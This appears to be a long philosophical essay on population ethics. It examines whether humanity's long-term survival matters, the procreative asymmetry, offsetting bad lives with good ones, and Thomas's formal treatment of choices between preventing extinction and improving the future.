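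Samuel Scheffler argues that human extinction matters to people already alive. He asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In another scenario, nobody dies early but everyone is infertile. He thinks many of our activities would seem pointless, such as searching for a cancer cure that might take decades to find. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, in the specific sense that humanity's imminent end would do more than our own to undermine our ability to treat other things as mattering.

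Scheffler's reason concerns necessary people, so it counts even on a hard view, and it applies even when nobody dies early. It probably gets stronger as the future gets longer, then levels off. A cancer researcher needs patients to exist a few decades from now, and someone devoted to a language or a religion may need several centuries of successors, but few projects become more worthwhile because humanity will last ten million years instead of one million.

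Humanity will end at some point. If we postpone extinction, we spare ourselves the loss that Scheffler describes, but some later generation will suffer it. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour hastening the end eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason.

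People who died long ago may also have a stake in whether humanity survives. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to become extinct would wrong those who sacrificed life, limb or livelihood for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. Whether this reason to avoid extinction grows with the size of the future population depends on what makes a sacrifice worthwhile. If a soldier died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom, a few more generations may be enough to make his sacrifice worthwhile. If his sacrifice becomes more worthwhile with every additional person who benefits, the reason does grow. But then the happiness of possible people gives us a requiring reason after all, through our debt to the soldier, and a defender of the asymmetry should be suspicious of that.

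In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick considers the idea that humanity is valuable in itself, which would give us a reason to preserve it that doesn't depend on anybody's interests. Mogensen groups this idea with other views on which we should conserve existing things of value. We can think a museum ought to preserve a great painting without thinking anyone ought to produce as many paintings as possible.

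A population of a few million could keep humanity going, so a reason to conserve humanity doesn't get stronger as more people are alive at a time. It may get stronger the longer humanity would last. If we multiplied the value of conserving humanity by the number of years it lasts, tiny chances of a very long future could again dominate our choices, but we don't seem to have to multiply just because we value conserving something. Thomas allows for a moderate position, on which the non-welfare value of humanity's continuing means that we ought to choose the Good Future, though not if it required sacrifices nearly as large as those the total view would justify.

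The position also depends on what has to survive, which Frick leaves open, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’*. She doubts that most people, when pressed, take humanity to be simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate entity that is independent of its members, and they often build their reasons for valuing humanity into the definition. If humanity is a biological species, it would survive in a small band of people who had lost all science and art. But if humanity includes those achievements, the band might not count as its survival in the sense that matters, and a catastrophe that destroyed them could be nearly as bad as extinction.

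Finneron-Burns had earlier approached extinction through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On the usual version, only individuals' reasons can justify rejecting a principle. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, contractualists would have no objection.

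In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute the assumption, which they find in both Frick and Finneron-Burns, that merely possible people have no claim to be created. If such people do have claims, the asymmetry is mistaken, and even one claim might be enough to require the Good Future if the living would sacrifice nothing for it. If they would have to sacrifice something, the number of claims might still matter less than it does on the total view. Contractualists typically compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so 10²⁰ modest claims needn't outweigh one living person's claim not to suffer terribly.

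In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us as "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. Their rights are less stringent than ours, since being an expected person matters only because being an actual person has value. On this view, people now alive take priority when the interests at stake are equally weighty, but we may not ignore severe climate damage to future people for the sake of trivial benefits to ourselves.

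This theory can make our obligations to a long future quite demanding, but it doesn't easily explain what is wrong with having no future people. Floris distinguishes expected persons from merely possible ones, who could exist but never will. If we made extinction certain, there would be no expected persons, only merely possible ones. Their absence would violate rights only if we added a right to come into existence, which would reopen the dispute about whether possible people have a claim to be created.

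### Extinction and smaller catastrophes on the total view

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether anyone who accepts the total view should put preventing extinction ahead of almost everything else. They grant that value increases in proportion to the number of good lives, whenever people live them, and that nearly all of those lives are in the far future. But they object that saving lives now also changes later populations, because the survivors may have descendants. The usual argument for giving priority to preventing extinction assumes *Recovery*, that the population eventually returns to its old path after any catastrophe short of extinction. It also assumes that saving lives is the cheapest way to raise the long-run population.

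Alexandrie and Eden suppose that governments already divide their spending so as to save as many current lives as possible. At the margin, a dollar then saves the same expected number of current lives whichever risk it is spent on. So a dollar buys ten times as large a reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 10% of people as in the probability of extinction. A donor who cares about all generations should therefore compare risks by what they call the long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all current and future lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost. For extinction this is 100/100, or 1. For the smaller catastrophe it is 1 if the population stays 10% lower forever, less than 1 if the population recovers, and more than 1 if the gap widens.

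Whether the population recovers depends on how people decide to have children. The table shows what three models predict will happen after a catastrophe that kills people but leaves buildings, machines and land intact.

| Model | What determines fertility | Does the population recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | norms about the ideal family | no |
| Barro-Becker | parents' wealth and wages | not necessarily |
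| Malthusian | the supply of natural resources | yes |

In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern fertility, the gap can even widen. If half the population died, each survivor would have twice as much capital, so wages would rise. Parents could afford more children, but time spent raising them would also cost more in lost earnings. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the second effect is strong enough to widen the gap when the catastrophe kills more than about 13% of people. The ratio peaks at just under 2.4 when it kills about 35%. The Malthusian model does support Recovery, but it undermines the other assumption. If resources limit the population, permanently increasing resources permanently raises the population, and that might be cheaper than saving lives.

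Alexandrie separates these catastrophes from ones that destroy everything in equal proportion. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all capital and natural resources. The survivors have as much capital and land per person as before, so they have no economic reason to have more children than they otherwise would. None of the three models predicts a recovery. If the Good Future would have contained 10²⁰ people, it would now contain half as many, and the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.

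The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a donor who buys bed nets at about $5,000 per life saved and adds $40,000 of capital for each survivor, so that capital per person stays the same. If the population stays larger as a result, and the future would otherwise contain 10²⁴ lives, each $100 the donor spends creates about 275 billion future lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate 200 million for each $100 spent on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their figure literally and don't recommend the scheme as the best use of a donor's money.

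The most important reply is that a model of family decisions would have to stay accurate for as long as humanity lasts. Suppose the future is a million years long and the population returns to its old path after ten thousand. The ratio is then at most about 0.01, and preventing extinction is a hundred times as cost-effective. The population could recover if natural resources began to limit it again, for example because groups with high fertility came to predominate, although fertility is now below replacement in most rich and middle-income countries. But if there is even a one-in-ten chance that the loss is permanent, the expected ratio is at least 0.1. Preventing extinction is then at most ten times as cost-effective, which could be a large advantage but not an astronomical one.

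A second reply is that governments may not divide their spending as well as the framework assumes. If they neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, the next dollar could do much more to prevent extinction than the framework implies. Governments also can't easily buy protection against disasters of only one size. Preparing for pandemics makes mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks all less likely, so spending aimed at extinction also reduces smaller risks, and vice versa, which makes the two harder to compare.

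The asymmetry removes most of what is at stake in this dispute. The later generations lost to extinction and the descendants lost to a smaller catastrophe are all contingent people, so their happiness gives us no requiring reason to prevent either event. If governments had made the last dollar equally effective at saving people now alive, whether spent on preventing extinction or smaller catastrophes, the main reasons left to prefer preventing extinction would be those like Scheffler's and Frick's.

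## A long future in which some lives are miserable

Every life in the Good Future is worth living, but any real future of that length would include some lives that are not. If one person in a million had a miserable life, 10²⁰ future people would include 10¹⁴ miserable ones, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. According to the asymmetry, each of those miserable lives is a reason against the future, and we have no duty to create the good ones. Some philosophers have concluded that anyone who accepts the asymmetry should prefer extinction.

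Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, discusses a version of this argument from Nils Holtug. The last few people on Earth can either have children or let humanity die out, and they will be equally happy either way. Holtug's conclusion is that dying out would be better, but we can also state the argument in terms of what they ought to do:

1. If they have children, some of their descendants will have lives not worth living.
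2. Those bad lives count against having children.
3. The good lives of their other descendants don't count in favour of it.
4. If something counts against an option and nothing counts in favour of it, we ought not to choose it.
5. So they ought to let humanity die out.

The example leaves out violent deaths and the loss of meaning that Scheffler describes. These hardly grow with the length of the future, whereas the number of miserable people does. Premise 1 is close to certain and premise 2 is half of the asymmetry, so a defender of the asymmetry has to reject premise 3 or premise 4.

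### The Harm Minimization View

The whole argument holds under one well-known theory of the asymmetry, which Thomas calls the Harm Minimization View and credits to a 1982 paper by Michael McDermott. It is Meacham's theory without the pairing of different people. For each option, we take everyone who would exist, add up how much better off each of them could have been under another option, counting non-existence as zero, and choose the option with the smallest total.

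If we create Eve at −1, the total harm is 1, and if we don't, it is 0, so we ought not to create her. If her level would be +1, the total harm is 0 either way, so we may do as we like. A single rule therefore gives both halves of the asymmetry. But suppose we can create Eve and Cain at 10 together with Abel at −1. The total harm is 1 if we create them, because Abel could have had zero, and 0 if we create nobody. On this view, we ought not to create them, even if a billion others with lives as good as Eve's were created with them.

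The view has extreme implications when the numbers are large. Suppose the 10¹⁴ miserable people would each have a welfare level of −10, for a total harm of 10¹⁵. If all eight billion people now alive died tonight and lost 40 units each, the total harm would be 3.2 × 10¹¹. The first harm is more than three thousand times the second, so the view favours killing everybody. Meacham recognised that the theory's implication about extinction is a problem and suggested that considerations outside the theory might override it. Thomas is unsure that any are strong enough, given how many bad lives there could be. A right not to be killed would presumably rule out the killing, but it wouldn't rule out a policy of having no more children.

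The view also has a flaw that has nothing to do with extinction, which Thomas illustrates with a case from Jacob Ross:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | −200 | 100 | 220 |

Option 2 is clearly the best choice, and the view itself implies that we should choose it over either of the others if only those two were available. When all three are available, however, the view requires option 1, because Eve could have had 100 in an option that would have ruined Adam's life. McDermott gave up the view for this kind of reason in *Harms and objections*.

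*Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2026) explains that, on his revised theory, a person can reasonably object to an option only if some alternative is better for her and involves less total harm. That makes option 2 permissible, but Abel's objection still stands, because he would be better off never existing and creating nobody involves less total harm.

Horton's complaint theory does better here because it also requires that the alternative give a greater sum of welfare to the people who would exist under the option in question. Creating nobody would give Eve, Cain and Abel a sum of 0 instead of 19, so Abel can't reasonably object. Yet Campbell and Kaczmarek show that both theories sometimes permit us to create only a miserable person when we could have created only happy ones. Suppose we can create Ella alone at −9, Ella and Fred at 1 each, or Ella at −10 and Fred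 at 1,000. Both theories permit the first option because of what Fred could have had in the third. Campbell and Kaczmarek prove that any theory on which harmless acts are always permissible must accept at least one of four results: this kind of sadism, a worse version of Ross's problem, permission to inflict unlimited harm, or situations in which every option is wrong.

### A coin that might land on its edge

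Thomas's main objection to the Harm Minimization View concerns risk. Suppose that Eve, if created, will have a splendid life, with welfare of 100, unless a tossed coin lands on its edge. In that case her life will be slightly bad, with welfare of −1. If the chance of that is one in a billion, creating her involves an expected harm of a billionth of a unit, and not creating her involves none. So if we minimise expected harm, we ought not to create her. By the same reasoning, since any child might have a slightly bad life, we ought not to have children at all unless somebody else benefits.

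McDermott suggested comparing Eve's welfare on each result with her *expected* welfare under the alternative. But her expected welfare if we don't create her is zero, which is still more than −1, so we still may not create her. Meacham seems to compare expected welfare under both options, which does permit us to create her. But if non-existence counts as zero when calculating expected welfare, then someone who could have had a guaranteed welfare of 10, and instead gets only a tiny chance of existing, is harmed by nearly 10. This comes close to requiring us to create happy people.

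This is why Thomas applies the asymmetry to people's expected welfare. He then argues from risks to one person to mixtures of good and bad lives:

1. We may create one person who has a two-in-three chance of 10 and a one-in-three chance of −1, since her expected welfare is about 6.3.
2. We may therefore create three people with those prospects, even if we know that exactly one of them will end up at −1. From each person's point of view, the choice is the same as before.
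3. Whoever is unlucky, the result is two lives at 10 and one at −1. So we may also create Eve, Cain and Abel, knowing that Abel will be the unlucky one.

Thomas tentatively endorses a general principle he calls the Group-Level Asymmetry. Under this principle, we may create additional people if their lives will be good on average, but we don't have to, and we ought not to create them if their lives will be bad on average.

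Someone could accept step 2 but reject step 3, because the person in step 1 has a chance of happiness to set against her risk of misery and Abel has no such chance. Step 2 is probably enough for most choices about the long run, because we seldom know in advance which future people will be miserable. It would not be enough if we could identify the victims beforehand, as we can with animals bred for a factory farm.

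### Is offsetting principled?

On the Group-Level Asymmetry, good lives can *offset* bad ones by giving us permitting reasons, but not requiring ones, to create both. This makes the phrase "count in favour" ambiguous in Holtug's argument as stated above. If only requiring reasons count in favour of an option, premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, because a permitting reason may be enough to make the option acceptable. If permitting reasons count too, premise 4 is more plausible but premise 3 is false.

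It wouldn't be quite fair to suspect defenders of the asymmetry of adding permitting reasons just to avoid endorsing extinction, because we need such reasons in other parts of ethics. The danger to me of running into a burning building can make it permissible to stay outside without making it wrong to go in. The coin case also supports permitting reasons without relying on any view about extinction, since nearly everyone thinks that a couple may run a small risk of having an unhappy child, and the child's likely happiness seems to be what justifies the risk. Pummer's view depends on permitting reasons even more heavily, because he counts the suffering inside good lives against creating them.

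It is harder to say whether one person's happiness can justify another's misery. Thomas notes that McMahan, who draws a similar distinction between the "reason-giving" and "cancelling" weight of a benefit, applies it most clearly to goods and bads within a single life. Abel's happy childhood may make up for his painful old age, but he gets nothing from Eve's happiness. A defender of a hard view also has to explain why Eve's happiness can justify Abel's misery but not a small loss to Adam. Offsetting misery with happiness therefore seems well supported when everyone shares the risk, and much less so when we know who will suffer.

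### Would extinction be better?

Holtug's own conclusion is about value, so it needs a different fourth premise, that a bad thing together with a neutral thing is bad overall. Frick calls this the decomposition principle. Mogensen replies that defenders of the asymmetry already have to reject it, since greedy neutrality means that adding good lives can cancel something bad. He shows that the bad thing can be a miserable life:

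| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Abel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One good life, one bad | 5 | 5 | −1 |

The third outcome is plausibly better than the second, because Eve gains 4 and Abel loses only 2. Extinction is not better than the second outcome, because the second outcome only adds two lives worth living. So extinction can't be better than the third outcome either, even though Abel's life there is bad.

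This is a good reply to Holtug, and it lets defenders of the asymmetry avoid saying that extinction would be better than survival. But Mogensen points out in his 2023 report on human survival that greedy neutrality may also cancel out whatever value there is in humanity's continuing, in which case extinction would be no worse than survival.

### Benatar's argument

Some philosophers accept that it would be better if no more people came into existence. The best known is David Benatar, who argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a net harm. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out. On his view, the pains in a life are a disadvantage compared with never existing and the pleasures are not an advantage, so even a very happy person who had a single headache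 would have been better off never existing.

Mogensen thinks that Benatar makes the same mistake as Holtug, this time within one life. He imagines Davina, who lives through two periods:

1. Benatar accepts that a life with mild pleasure throughout and no pain, (1, 1), is no worse for her than never existing.
2. A life of bliss followed by slight suffering, (5, −1), seems better for her than (1, 1).
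3. So (5, −1) can't be worse for her than never existing.

To avoid this, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth accepting some pain for greater happiness at another time, and few people would agree. But he also argues that we overestimate how well our lives go, and Mogensen's reply doesn't address this. In one international survey, 83.6% of people described themselves as very or quite happy. If such answers are badly exaggerated, a large share of lives may be bad by ordinary standards, and we could reach a bleak view of the future without Benatar's more unusual claims.

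### Suffering that nothing can make up for

Offsetting also fails if some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness elsewhere could justify it. Knutsson and Vinding call ethical views "suffering-focused" if they give foremost priority to reducing suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* lists Magnus Vinding among the writers who hold that the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, he criticizes William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* for never addressing whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, although our priorities depend on the answer.

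Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a view of this kind follows from premises that many people would accept without assuming the asymmetry. One is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Another is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. He also assumes that we can rank all populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking. The argument then goes as follows:

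1. If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives, so is a single tortured life. Otherwise one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of slightly bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten billion times that number.
2. Take any population of good lives, however large. Some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it.
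3. One tortured life is worse than that number of slightly bad lives.
4. So one tortured life outweighs the whole population of good lives.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, largely because it seems to favour extinction. We could avoid it by accepting that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, or by saying that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Denying that we can rank all populations helps less, because although it might then take ten billion tortured lives to outweigh the good ones, that is only one in ten billion of the people in the Good Future.

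Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”* replies that such a view needn't favour extinction. Killing and violating rights may be comparably bad, so it matters a great deal whether humanity ends in violence or because everyone decides not to have children. People might also learn to abolish suffering, or reduce it among wild animals, and if all sentient life disappeared, it might evolve again in a worse form. The reply also questions whether an empty world would be bad at all. Knutsson (2015), crediting Meacham, makes the related point that comparisons between survival and extinction are weak evidence against the asymmetry because they bring in irrelevant considerations. This is a fair reason not to treat the extinction verdict as a decisive objection, although Holtug's example removes most of those considerations and many people will still find his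 conclusion hard to believe.

### How many bad lives, and how bad?

This example involves a million future people whose existence would not affect anyone else. Those with good lives have a welfare level of 50. The last column combines offsetting with the claim that nothing can offset a life at −1,000.

| People with bad lives | Sum of welfare | Total view | Offsetting | Harm Minimization View | Offsetting with a limit |
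|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at −10 | 49.94 million | must create | may create | must not | may create |
| 1,000 at −1,000 | 48.95 million | must create | may create | must not | must not |
| 600,000 at −10 | 14 million | must create | may create | must not | may create |
| 100,000 at −1,000 | −55 million | must not | must not | must not | must not |

The third row should worry defenders of offsetting. Most of these people have lives not worth living, yet offsetting permits creating them all because the happy minority's lives are five times as good as the others' are bad. Offsetting fails only when more than about 83% of people are miserable if bad lives are at −10, or more than about 4.8% if they are at −1,000. If good lives offset bad ones at only half their value, these limits fall to about 71% and 2.4%.

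The share of bad lives may be far higher than human surveys suggest if we include animals, as Mogensen does. Farmers in the United States raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, more than the number of people alive that year. Some writers think these chickens have wretched lives, but the economists Norwood and Lusk judge their lives worth living on average. If a chicken's life had a value of −0.1, 500 such lives would cancel out one human life with a value of 50. If its value were −10, five would. Human extinction would end factory farming but leave wild animals, whose lives may also be mostly bad. Digital minds could one day outnumber humans and animals.

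The length of the future affects these views differently. If we multiply the population in the first row by 10¹⁴, with the same mix of lives, offsetting still permits us either to create it or not to, because the average hasn't changed. On the Harm Minimization View, the reason against creating it becomes 10¹⁴ times as strong. For someone who thinks that nothing can offset a life at −1,000, the decision depends on the chance that at least one person will have such a life. In a population that large, even a one-in-a-trillion risk for each person makes this practically certain.

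## Paying to prevent extinction or paying to improve the future

The last two cases asked whether there should be a long future at all. A government could instead spend its money on making a long future better, in case there is one. Thomas ends his paper by comparing three options:

- *A: keep the status quo.* The future will very probably be great. There is a small chance that it will be drab and an equally small chance of extinction.
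- *B: pay to remove the extinction risk.* A great future replaces the extinct one.
- *C: pay the same to change the trajectory.* A great future replaces the drab one.

A drab future has as many people as a great one, but their lives are on average barely worth living, and some are bad. Thomas assumes that B and C have the same expected total welfare, that A has less, and that none of the people C brings about would exist in the drab future.

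Suppose the great future contains 1,000 people at level 10, and the drab future contains 900 people at level 1 and 100 at level −9. The drab lives then average zero, slightly worse than in Thomas's description, so B and C have equal expected total welfare.

| Option | 98% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | Cost to the living | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | great | drab | extinct | 0 | 9,800 |
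| B | great | drab | great | 2 | 9,898 |
| C | great | great, with new people | extinct | 2 | 9,898 |

The last column leaves out the welfare the living have under A, which is the same in every row. The cost of 2 is the net loss to the living, counting anything they gain from B or C. On the total view, we must choose B or C, and it doesn't matter which.

### Three principles for choices under risk

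The asymmetry, as stated so far, does not cover a 1% chance of a drab future. Thomas extends it to such cases with three principles about when we must treat two choices alike.

*Personwise Supervenience* applies when two choices look the same from each person's point of view. Suppose we toss a fair coin. On heads, Adam would get 10 under the first option and 5 under the second. On tails, he would get 2 and 8. If we swap Adam's outcomes for heads and tails and leave Eve's unchanged, he still has a 50% chance of facing each pair of numbers, so the principle implies that the swap can't affect which option is permissible.

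*Statewise Supervenience* is a form of impartiality. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Adam would get 10 rather than 5, and Eve 3 rather than 4. Swapping the two people makes no difference, because one person would still get 10 rather than 5 and the other 3 rather than 4.

Under *Scale Invariance*, giving everyone the same number of clones doesn't change which options are permissible, provided each clone fares exactly as the original does whatever happens.

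From these principles Thomas proves that what a theory implies about choices without risk determines what it implies about choices with risk. (The proof covers choices with finitely many possible outcomes, each with a rational probability.) We calculate the *expected* number of people who face each combination of welfare levels, then treat it as the actual number. Our example is therefore equivalent to a riskless choice about a hundred planets like ours. Under A, 98 of them will have great futures, one will have a drab future and one will be empty. B fills the empty planet, C replaces the population of the drab one, and either option leaves the living on every planet 2 units worse off.

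The theorem doesn't favour the asymmetry. If we maximise total welfare when there is no risk, it implies that we should maximise expected total welfare when there is. If we maximise average welfare, it implies that we should maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which isn't the same as the expected average. The theorem also implies that verdicts about choices in which only one person might exist determine the verdicts about all other choices. This is why the earlier arguments could move from one person's gamble to a group whose fates are certain.

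Some philosophers will reject one of these principles. An egalitarian may care whether Adam and Eve do well on the same coin toss, which makes no difference under Personwise Supervenience. A doubt about Statewise Supervenience bears more directly on our subject. Suppose we can either create Eve with a welfare of 1 if the coin lands heads, or create her with a welfare of 10 if it lands tails. Arguably, we ought to choose the second option for Eve's sake. Now suppose the first option would create Ann and the second would create Bea. We can no longer choose the second option for the sake of one person who might exist either way, yet Statewise Supervenience requires the same verdict.

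Thomas replies that the two choices may differ only in how we label the people. If "Ann" refers to Eve on heads and to somebody else on tails, and "Bea" the reverse, then redescribing the first choice with these names turns it into the second. He admits that this move looks suspicious. But anyone who wants to forbid it has to say which ways of picking out future people are the right ones, and he thinks the philosopher Anna Mahtani has shown that this is not easy. His defence seems reasonable when the people are centuries away and nobody can pick them out.

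### Four formulas

Having dealt with risk, Thomas needs only a theory of riskless choices between two options. He gives four, one for each combination of narrow or wide with soft or hard. Each is a formula for R(x/y), the strength of the reasons for choosing x when y is the only alternative. We ought to choose x if R is positive and y if it is negative, and we may choose either if it is zero.

The formulas represent permitting reasons with an operation he calls *offsetting*. When one number is offset by another of the opposite sign, the second moves the first towards zero but not past it. So −2 offset by 1 is −1, and −2 offset by 100 is 0. If the signs match, the first number doesn't change, so 7 offset by 91 is still 7.

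The narrow formulas have three terms:

- N is the total welfare of necessary people under x, minus their total under y.
- M is the same difference for contingent people with bad lives. It is positive if x contains less misery.
- G is the same difference for contingent people with good lives.

On the *narrow, soft* view, **R = (N + M) offset by G**, so extra happiness can cancel both losses to the living and extra misery. On the *narrow, hard* view, **R = N + (M offset by G)**, so extra happiness can cancel misery among contingent people but not losses to the living.

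A wide view has to compare different people, and so needs some way of matching them. Meacham pairs them so as to make the harm as small as possible. Thomas objects that this makes the pairing inconsistent over time. He proposes instead that we consider every way of pairing as many contingent people as possible, and proceed as if each were equally likely to be correct. In practice this means working with averages. Let x be the option with at least as many people. We divide its contingent people into a matched group, equal in number to the contingent people in y, and an excess group, and give both groups the same average welfare. The excess people are statistical, since nobody in particular is one of them. There are then two new terms:

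- S is the total welfare of the matched group in x, minus the total for the contingent people in y.
- E is the total welfare of the excess group.

On the *wide, hard* view, **R = N + S, plus E if E is negative**. The *wide, soft* view is the same, except that when E is positive, **R = (N + S) offset by E**.

Under risk, expected totals replace totals. A person counts as necessary in a given state if she would exist in that state under both options. The average is expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people.

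### When "ought to choose" runs in a circle

The formulas compare options two at a time, and the results don't always fit together. Thomas gives this example:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On the narrow, hard view, we ought to choose 2 over 1, because Adam gains 5 and the others have good lives. We ought to choose 3 over 2, because the same three people exist in both and gain 30 in total. But we ought to choose 1 over 3, because Adam would lose 5 under 3 and nobody has a claim to be created, so whichever option we choose, we ought to have chosen another.

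Voting theorists know this problem from elections in which one majority prefers candidate A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Thomas adapts Markus Schulze's *beatpath* voting rule, replacing the size of a majority with the strength of our reasons. Options form a chain if we ought to choose each one over the one before, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest step. Option X defeats option Y if the strongest chain from Y to X is stronger than any chain from X to Y. We may choose any option that no other option defeats.

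In the example, the step from 2 to 3 has a strength of 30. The only chain back goes through 1, in two steps of strength 5, so 3 defeats 2. The chains between 1 and 3 have a strength of 5 in both directions, so neither defeats the other, and we may choose 1 or 3.

The beatpath rule uses strengths because a rule based only on whether chains exist would permit obvious mistakes. If we added a fourth option, exactly like 1 except that Adam has 99, it would be worse than 1. Yet a chain would lead from 1 to the fourth option through 2 and 3, and we ought to take each step, so the cruder rule couldn't exclude it. The beatpath rule does exclude it, because the weakest step in that chain has a strength of 4, while the weakest step on the way back has a strength of 5.

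When the number of options is finite, at least one always survives. If we ought to choose one option over each of the others, it is the only survivor. Thomas doesn't fully defend the rule, which assumes that we can compare the strengths of any two reasons. He also leaves aside sequences of choices, which caused serious problems for wide views in Thornley's dilemma.

### The three options compared

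Among the possible futures, B and A differ only in the last column, where B creates 1,000 people at happiness 10 and A creates nobody. At a probability of 1%, that is 100 expected units of happiness for contingent people, but B also imposes a certain loss of 2 on the living. On the soft views the happiness cancels the loss and R is 0, but on the hard views it can't, so we ought to choose A, with a strength of 2.

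C and A differ only in the drab case, where C prevents 100 bad lives containing 900 units of misery, or 9 in expectation. C is worse by 2 for the living, so on both narrow views the reason for C is 9 − 2 = 7. The good lives under C exceed those under A by 91 in expectation, which also favors C but adds nothing to the reason for it on these views. On the wide views, we compare totals because the number of people is the same under both options. C is better by 100 because of the people it replaces and worse by 2 for the living, which gives 98.

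On the narrow views, C has 9 fewer units of misery than B but also 9 fewer units of happiness, since B's good lives come to 109 and C's to 100. The two differences cancel exactly. On the wide views, B has 20 expected contingent people, ten from the drab case and ten from the case where it prevents extinction, with a total of 100 and an average of 5. C has ten, with an average of 10. The matched group therefore gets 50 under B and its counterparts get 100 under C, a difference of 50 in C's favour. B's excess group also has a total of 50, which cancels that difference on the wide, soft view but counts for nothing on the wide, hard view, so there the difference remains.

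| View | B or A? | C or A? | C or B? | With all three available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | either | C, by 7 | either | B or C |
| Narrow, hard | A, by 2 | C, by 7 | either | only C |
| Wide, hard | A, by 2 | C, by 98 | C, by 50 | only C |
| Wide, soft | either | C, by 98 | either | B or C |
| Total view | B, by 98 | C, by 98 | either | B or C |

None of the four versions of the asymmetry here requires us to prevent extinction, but all of them forbid us from doing nothing. Thomas finds the second result more surprising, especially on the narrow, soft view, which is the most permissive.

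The narrow, hard row has an odd result. We could choose either B or C if they were the only options, but adding A rules out B, even though we may not choose A either. The beatpath rule excludes B because C beats A and A beats B, which forms a chain from C to B. This resembles Thornley's story about the cherry pie, but here there is a fair explanation. Without A, the living lose 2 units whatever we do. With A available, they could keep those units, and choosing B would take them away without preventing any misery.

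The beatpath rule otherwise matters little in this example, because the three options don't beat one another in a circle. A simpler rule, which lets us choose any option that no other option beats directly, gives the same verdicts on all four views.

### The bad lives in the drab future

On the narrow views, the whole case for C comes from the 100 people at −9. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

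| Change to the example | Narrow, soft | Narrow, hard | Wide, hard | Wide, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B or C | C | C | B or C |
| The drab future is 1,000 people at +1 | any | A | C | B or C |
| B and C each cost the living 12 | any | A | C | B or C |
| Extinction would also cost the living 400 | B or C | B | C | B or C |

In the second row, the drab future is mediocre, but nobody in it has a bad life. A narrow view then gives us no requiring reason to replace it with a great future. The soft version allows either choice, and the hard version forbids us to spend anything on the future. The change makes little difference on the wide views. The third row has the same effect, because 12 exceeds the 9 expected units of misery that C prevents. On the wide views, C would be worth up to 100.

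Suppose that for the same 2 units we could ensure only that, if the drab future came about, its 100 miserable people would never exist. The other 900 would live as before, at +1. On the narrow views, the reason to do this rather than nothing has a strength of 7, the same as the reason to bring about a great future instead. On the wide views it is also 7, but the reason for the great future is 98. So trajectory change covers two different projects, preventing misery and improving lives that would be worth living anyway, and only the first has support from every view. In his talk, Thomas draws much the same practical conclusion, that a great many views favour reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

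Even if bad lives were rare, a very large drab future would probably contain enough of them to support C. But on the narrow views, Thomas's description of C as a change from drab to great is a little misleading, because a great future would not be enough if it had the same number of miserable people.

The narrow, hard verdict also depends on how we let happiness offset misery. The formula first subtracts the happiness in one option from the happiness in the other, then uses the remainder to offset misery. If we instead let the happiness in each option offset the misery in that same option, the 9 expected units of happiness in the drab future would cancel its 9 units of misery. C would then prevent nothing that counts, and we would have to choose A.

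Thomas tentatively rejects this alternative because of a case in which one option creates Eve at 5 and Cain at −1, and the other creates only Abel, at 5. If offsetting happens within each option, Eve's happiness makes up for Cain's misery and we may choose either. Thomas thinks it more plausible that we ought to create Abel, since the first option contains no more happiness than the second to make up for Cain's misery. His judgment is attractive, and Pummer's permitting reasons rest on a similar comparison. But it is awkward for a narrow view to depend on this judgment, because it weighs Eve's happiness against Abel's, which narrow views otherwise rule out.

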